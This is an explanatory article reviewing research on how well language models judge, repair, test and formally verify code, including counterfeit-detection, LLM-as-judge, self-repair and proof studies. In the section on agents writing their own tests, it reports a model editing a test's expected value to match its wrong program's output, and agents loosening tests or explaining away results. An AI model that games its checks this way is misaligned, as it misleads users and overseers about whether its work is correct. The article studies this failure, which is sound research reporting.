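Models were also no worse at judging their own counterfeits than those of other models. DeepSeek-Coder 33B judged 64% of its own ODEX programs correctly and between 62% and 65% of the other models'. This is evidence against the worry that a model will be especially bad at spotting mistakes it is likely to make itself. A second model still isn't a good safeguard, because the other models tested mostly misjudged counterfeits just as easily.

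Stronger models also did not write more convincing counterfeits. On ODEX, the open models correctly rejected 36% of StarCoder's counterfeits and 42% of those by DeepSeek-Coder 33B, so counterfeits from StarCoder, the weaker model, were if anything slightly harder to catch. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because problems were selected separately for each model. A problem was included only if the model had produced at least five correct programs and five counterfeits for it, which excluded problems the model always or never solved. A strong model's mistakes on tasks near its limits might look different.

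The paper provides little evidence about the strongest models of its time. For budget reasons, Gu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only a few of the sets, and neither model generated any of the counterfeits. GPT-4 was good at catching mistakes made by much weaker models, but this doesn't show that it would catch its own.

### Newer judges and different mistakes

Several later studies asked models to judge code, but they used different programs, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by the same models and some by people. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it was too lenient in Java, where it accepted 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones, and too strict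 in Python, where it accepted only 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones.

Strictness can also depend on how the question is put. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of several hundred tasks. They used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain and fix any fault. These are the results for HumanEval with the shortest and longest prompts:

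| Judge | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | Correct programs rejected: verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o's rise is too large to be noise. The smaller changes are less certain, because Jin and Chen report different rejection rates for the longest prompt later in the paper, 46% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. Almost half of the wrongful rejections were based on a claim that the program's logic was faulty, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the specification.

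Asking for an explanation made the verdicts worse, although reasoning had helped in the counterfeit study. The order probably matters, because Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first and the explanation came too late to inform it. Wei and colleagues had similarly found that reasoning written after an answer doesn't improve the answer. The longer prompts may also have implied that there was something to fix.

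All the judges except Llama and Mistral's model accepted fewer than 10% of the buggy HumanEval programs with every prompt. These programs had known or deliberately inserted bugs and weren't samples that a model had found plausible, so the results aren't directly comparable with the far worse ones from 2024. A judge that rejects a quarter or more of correct programs will also reject many wrong ones without understanding them. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy HumanEval program after the longest prompt, it identified the right type of bug in its explanation only 59% of the time, as judged by a second GPT-4o that compared the explanations with the known bugs.

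A stricter test is to ask for a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong output, because a model can't pass by just guessing that the program is wrong. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 wrong submissions by human contestants to Codeforces, a programming contest site. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, found a valid counterexample for 8.6% of them with a plain prompt. Showing it a correct solution raised this only to 9.3%. The researchers estimated from its contest rating that the model could solve about 49% of the problems.

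They chose difficult submissions, favouring those that had passed many tests and removing those that failed on random inputs. Comparing how often models refute these submissions with how often they solve whole problems therefore exaggerates the gap for ordinary bugs. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models can do now. It does show that a model's ability to solve a problem can differ from its ability to refute a wrong solution, as it did for GPT-3.5 with the brackets.

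The most recent evidence on models judging their own programs comes from *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026). Campos, Klassert and Ulges had two fairly small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs per problem and then judge each program with a single word. To make the results comparable, they averaged the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 57% and 74%.

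The models also leaned in different directions here. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of the programs when only 40% passed the tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, gpt-oss accepted 45% when 80% passed. The researchers had made gpt-oss skip its usual reasoning for these verdicts. Letting it reason raised its score modestly, from 62% to 68% on a sample of 498 programs, and used about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

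Campos and colleagues also looked for understanding in the models' internal activations. They trained probes on the activations to predict which programs would pass, and measured how often a probe ranked a passing program above a failing one. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe did this 89% of the time using activations from after the model had read the finished program. But it did equally well using activations from before the model had written any code, so it was mostly detecting which problems were hard for the model. When comparing programs for the same problem, the probe that used the finished program was right only 55% of the time, close to guessing.

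For gpt-oss, the corresponding figure was 77%, so that model's activations did carry information about which of its programs were wrong. The figure dropped to 61% when the researchers trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, so the information was partly specific to the language.

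## What can justify trust in generated code

Gu and colleagues ended the counterfeit study by advising caution about self-repair and about having a model rank its own candidate programs, especially without external feedback. External feedback is information about a program from a source other than the model's own judgement, such as a test, a proof checker or a human reviewer.

### What a weak judge is worth

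A made-up example shows why they were cautious. Suppose a model writes 100 correct programs and 100 incorrect ones, and a judge decides which to keep. The judge accepts 85% of the correct programs and 65% of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts are right 60% of the time, about as often as the open models' verdicts were on HumanEval. It keeps 85 correct programs and 65 incorrect ones, so only 57% of the programs it keeps are correct, compared with 50% if it picked programs at random.

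A judge with no bias and an accuracy of 80%, roughly what GPT-4 achieved, keeps 80 correct programs and 20 incorrect ones, so 80% of the programs it accepts are correct.

In general, if a share p of the candidates is right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right programs and a share b of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted programs that are right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The result depends heavily on p. If only 10% of the candidates are right, 13% of the programs the weak judge accepts are right, as are 31% of those the better judge accepts. So on tasks that the model rarely solves, most of the programs that even the better judge accepts are wrong.

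Asking the weak judge five times and keeping only the programs it accepts every time would raise 57% to 79% only if its errors were independent, which they probably aren't. GPT-4 got some CRUXEval problems wrong in all ten attempts, and a model that overlooks a detail once may well overlook it again.

### Repair with test results

In an earlier paper on self-repair, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala, Solar-Lezama and colleagues gave models more help than the counterfeit study did. They ran each program on the task's tests and showed the model the error message, or an input on which the program had given the wrong output. The model then explained the failure and wrote a corrected program. The tasks came from HumanEval and from APPS, whose problems range from introductory exercises to programming contests.

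The researchers compared repair with resampling at the same total number of programs. If a model writes n programs and r repairs of each, the fair comparison is with pass@k, where k = n + n·r.

With GPT-4 on APPS, generating ten programs and one repair of each solved 1.05 times as many tasks as generating 20 fresh programs. Two programs and ten repairs of each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. A varied first batch helped more than extra repairs, probably because it was more likely to include a program that was nearly right. The best settings gained 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama 13B on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS overall, but up to 34% on the contest problems.

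The researchers suspected that the models' explanations were holding repair back, so they replaced them. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's mistakes on APPS, GPT-3.5 did better than with its own explanations and better than with resampling. They then recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two people working on each. GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs per explanation, and these are the shares that passed the tests:

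| Problem difficulty | With GPT-4's explanations | With people's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

On a quick reading, the researchers found 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. People sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

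The counterfeit study left open whether repairs fail because the model misunderstands the bug or because it stays too close to the wrong program in its prompt. In this experiment, the wrong program was in the prompt both times and only the explanation changed, so misunderstanding must have caused many of the failures. It can't have caused all of them, since almost half of the repairs failed even with people's explanations. The experiment also didn't record how long people took, so it doesn't show whether their help was worth the time.

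Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, compared external feedback with a cheap internal signal. They trained probes on the activations of three small models to estimate how uncertain each model was about a task. Under one policy, the model rewrote its program up to five times until the estimated uncertainty fell below a threshold. Under the other, it rewrote the program until it passed the benchmark's tests, with the same limit. These are the pass@1 scores:

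| Model | HumanEval: first answer | HumanEval: uncertainty | HumanEval: tests | BigCodeBench: first answer | BigCodeBench: uncertainty | BigCodeBench: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 29% | 45% | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 81% | 77% | 87% | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 61% | 58% | 87% | 18% | 24% | 38% |

The gains from testing are less impressive than they look because the same tests decided when to stop and whether the final program counted as correct, so this policy could hardly lower the score. The HumanEval figures also come from only 31 problems, so a six-point gain means two more problems solved. The failure of the uncertainty signal is more informative. Using that signal lowered the score in five of six cases because the model threw away right answers along with wrong ones. Another measure of uncertainty tracked correctness closely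 in two of the models, but the researchers calculated it by running several programs on the tests, so it was also a form of external feedback. Much larger models might estimate their own uncertainty better.

### Agents that run code

Many programmers now use coding agents, which combine a language model with tools for running and editing programs. An agent doesn't need to predict what a function returns, because it can run the function. Models' errors in predicting long program runs therefore matter less when an interpreter is available. In *Codoku*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that an agent using GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes.

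Some evidence also suggests that skill at predicting execution doesn't carry over to practical work. Meta trained its Code World Model partly on recorded traces of Python programs. Chen and colleagues, in their study of long runs, cite an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version. Adding the traces raised its score on CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. However, the model was small and solved few of the issues either way, and Meta measured the SWE-bench score after further training, which may have diluted the effect of the traces.

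Some tasks require reasoning about code even when the agent has tools. Li and colleagues designed puzzles in which parts of a program are missing, so the agent can't simply run it. In their smallest example, a function receives a = 10 and b = 20 and must return 1050 through a particular branch. The solver must use the constant 500 once and the constant 0 twice. The function returns a + 2b + c, so the solver has to add 500 to b and set c to 0, which gives 10 + 2 × (20 + 500) + 0 = 1050. There are 16,200 ways to fill in the blanks, and six of them work.

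The 300 puzzles given to the agents averaged 59 blanks at the smallest size and 366 at the largest. Agents could use any tool, including the program that checks solutions, within limits of one hour, $15 and 128 model calls. Claude Opus 5 solved 63% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58%. On the largest puzzles, Claude Opus 5 solved 50% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 54%. Most failed runs hit one of the limits, but doubling all three let GPT-5.6 Sol solve only eight more of the large puzzles. The puzzles are artificial, and agents often solved them partly by writing search scripts, so the scores reflect both reasoning and skill with tools.

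### Where the expected result comes from

Running generated code has a more important limit as a basis for trust. An interpreter shows what a program returns, but a test must also state what the program should return. For example, the counterfeit `same_length` returns True for "a", "bb", "ccc", and running it reveals the mistake only to someone who already knows that the answer should be False.

An agent that writes its own tests has to supply the expected results, and it can get them wrong. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this in finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates. They gave six models 17 programming tasks and let them run and revise their code. The models submitted a program in 926 of 1,020 attempts, and 249 of these programs (about 27%) were wrong.

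One task was to calculate the stress in a metal bar stretched too far to return to its original length. Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, wrote a test with the correct expected stress, but its program failed the test. The model then replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output, instead of fixing the program. The program then passed the test but failed three of the researchers' five checks. On a similar task, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the program and the tests. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test that allowed an error larger than the expected answer, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

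The researchers had language models sort the 249 failures by type, and a failure could have several:

| Problem with the agent's own checks | Share of wrong submissions |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Tests checked only general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| Tests and program shared an error or an unchecked assumption | 28.5% |
| Agent changed the test or explained away the result | 12.0% |
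| Agent changed the program after its last test | 6.0% |
| Tests were too permissive | 4.4% |

These shares are approximate. The three models that did the initial sorting agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and another model decided the rest. The table also covers only wrong submissions, so it doesn't show how often an agent's tests are misleading overall.

Hamdi and colleagues also found that writing programs and writing tests are partly separate skills. When models answered without tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, 87.1% of the time. But only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones the researchers had prepared. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both tasks.

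The researchers then split the work between these two models. GPT-6 Astra wrote the program, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the specification without seeing the source code and decided when to submit. The estimated chance of three successes in a row was 88.8% for the pair, compared with 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra alone and 79.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 alone. But neither model could run code when working alone, so part of the gain may have come from the tools and the extra computation. The tester also approved six wrong programs in 85 attempts. A separate tester is less likely to repeat the programmer's mistakes, but both models can still misread the specification in the same way.

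### Proofs and specifications

A machine-checked proof can cover every input, or every input within a stated range, while even good tests cover only some. The proof is a series of logical steps showing that the program's code meets a formal specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's hallucinations do no harm in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

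A sound checker makes b zero in the earlier formula, so every program it accepts meets the formal specification, even if the model that wrote the proof is often wrong. Solar-Lezama's Sketch similarly relied on its checker.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a recent use of this approach. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. OSS-Fuzz looks for bugs by running programs on many automatically generated inputs. Nobody could read the 180 million lines of proof, so trust in them depends on the checker. While writing the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

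*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 of the small programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to test the libraries. They show that these programs finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every specified input smaller than 64 megabytes, which is more inputs than testing could ever cover. The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it also depends on how well the model matches real machines.

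A program can meet this specification and still give wrong answers. The counterfeit same_length doesn't crash on a list of strings, so a proof that it finishes normally would be valid, even though the function would still return True when it should return False. Ruling out that mistake would take a specification that defines the correct answer for every list.

In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus made this point in *The proof is in the spec*, after an Anthropic employee described having Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software package into formal logic, which led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a checked proof covers only its own specification and its own model of the software. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells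 verification services, which gives them an interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If a model misreads a request and writes both the program and the formal specification, the checker may accept a correct proof of the wrong property. Kimi K3 made the same kind of mistake with its tests.

### Solar-Lezama's public views

Solar-Lezama told the *New York Times* that reasoning about a piece of code and tracking down a bug across a large system were things "the current models really don't know how to do", according to an undated MIT News notice. This fits the results of his 2024 papers fairly well, but it would be too sweeping for the models of 2026. Gemini 3 Pro predicts the outputs of short functions almost perfectly, and Claude has found bugs that people had missed for years.

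In July 2025, Solar-Lezama and Gu presented a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Position*, Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) called AI's progress in software engineering remarkable but argued that full automation was still a significant challenge. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), Solar-Lezama objected that popular accounts reduce the field to "the undergrad programming part", writing a small function to someone else's specification. HumanEval tests this skill. Professional programmers also reorganise old code, move it between languages and review each other's changes. Solar-Lezama added that the standard methods for finding relevant code easily fail when two pieces of code do the same thing but look different.

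In the same article, Gu said that the tests models write for their own code tend to be superficial, and that models have no good way to show users which parts of a program they have low confidence in. Developers therefore risk trusting code that compiles and then fails in use.

In a podcast that MIT published on 21 April 2026, Solar-Lezama warned that developers had fixed the simple ways of attacking agents but that major vulnerabilities remained, according to the summary in MIT CSAIL Alliances' *How Enterprises are Getting AI Wrong with MIT CSAIL Armando Solar-Lezama* (2026). He considered it a gamble to use agents in high-stakes settings without understanding those risks. Correct code doesn't remove them, since an attacker may be able to misuse an agent whose programs all work as intended.

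*Training the Next Generation of Computer Scientists with MIT Professor Armando Solar-Lezama* (Woods, 22 May 2026) reports that he expects models to get much better at anything people can check quickly and easily, because such tasks are easy to train on. Output prediction is one example, since an interpreter can supply any number of correct answers. It is much harder to check automatically whether a program does what its user wanted.

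He also said that these tools most help people who know the basics well and can quickly tell when the tool is wrong. He cited no measurements, but the self-repair experiment offers some support, since GPT-4 fixed more of its programs when people explained the mistakes. He wants universities to emphasize skills that are hard to grade, such as judging a design, because introductory courses have tended to teach what is easy to check.
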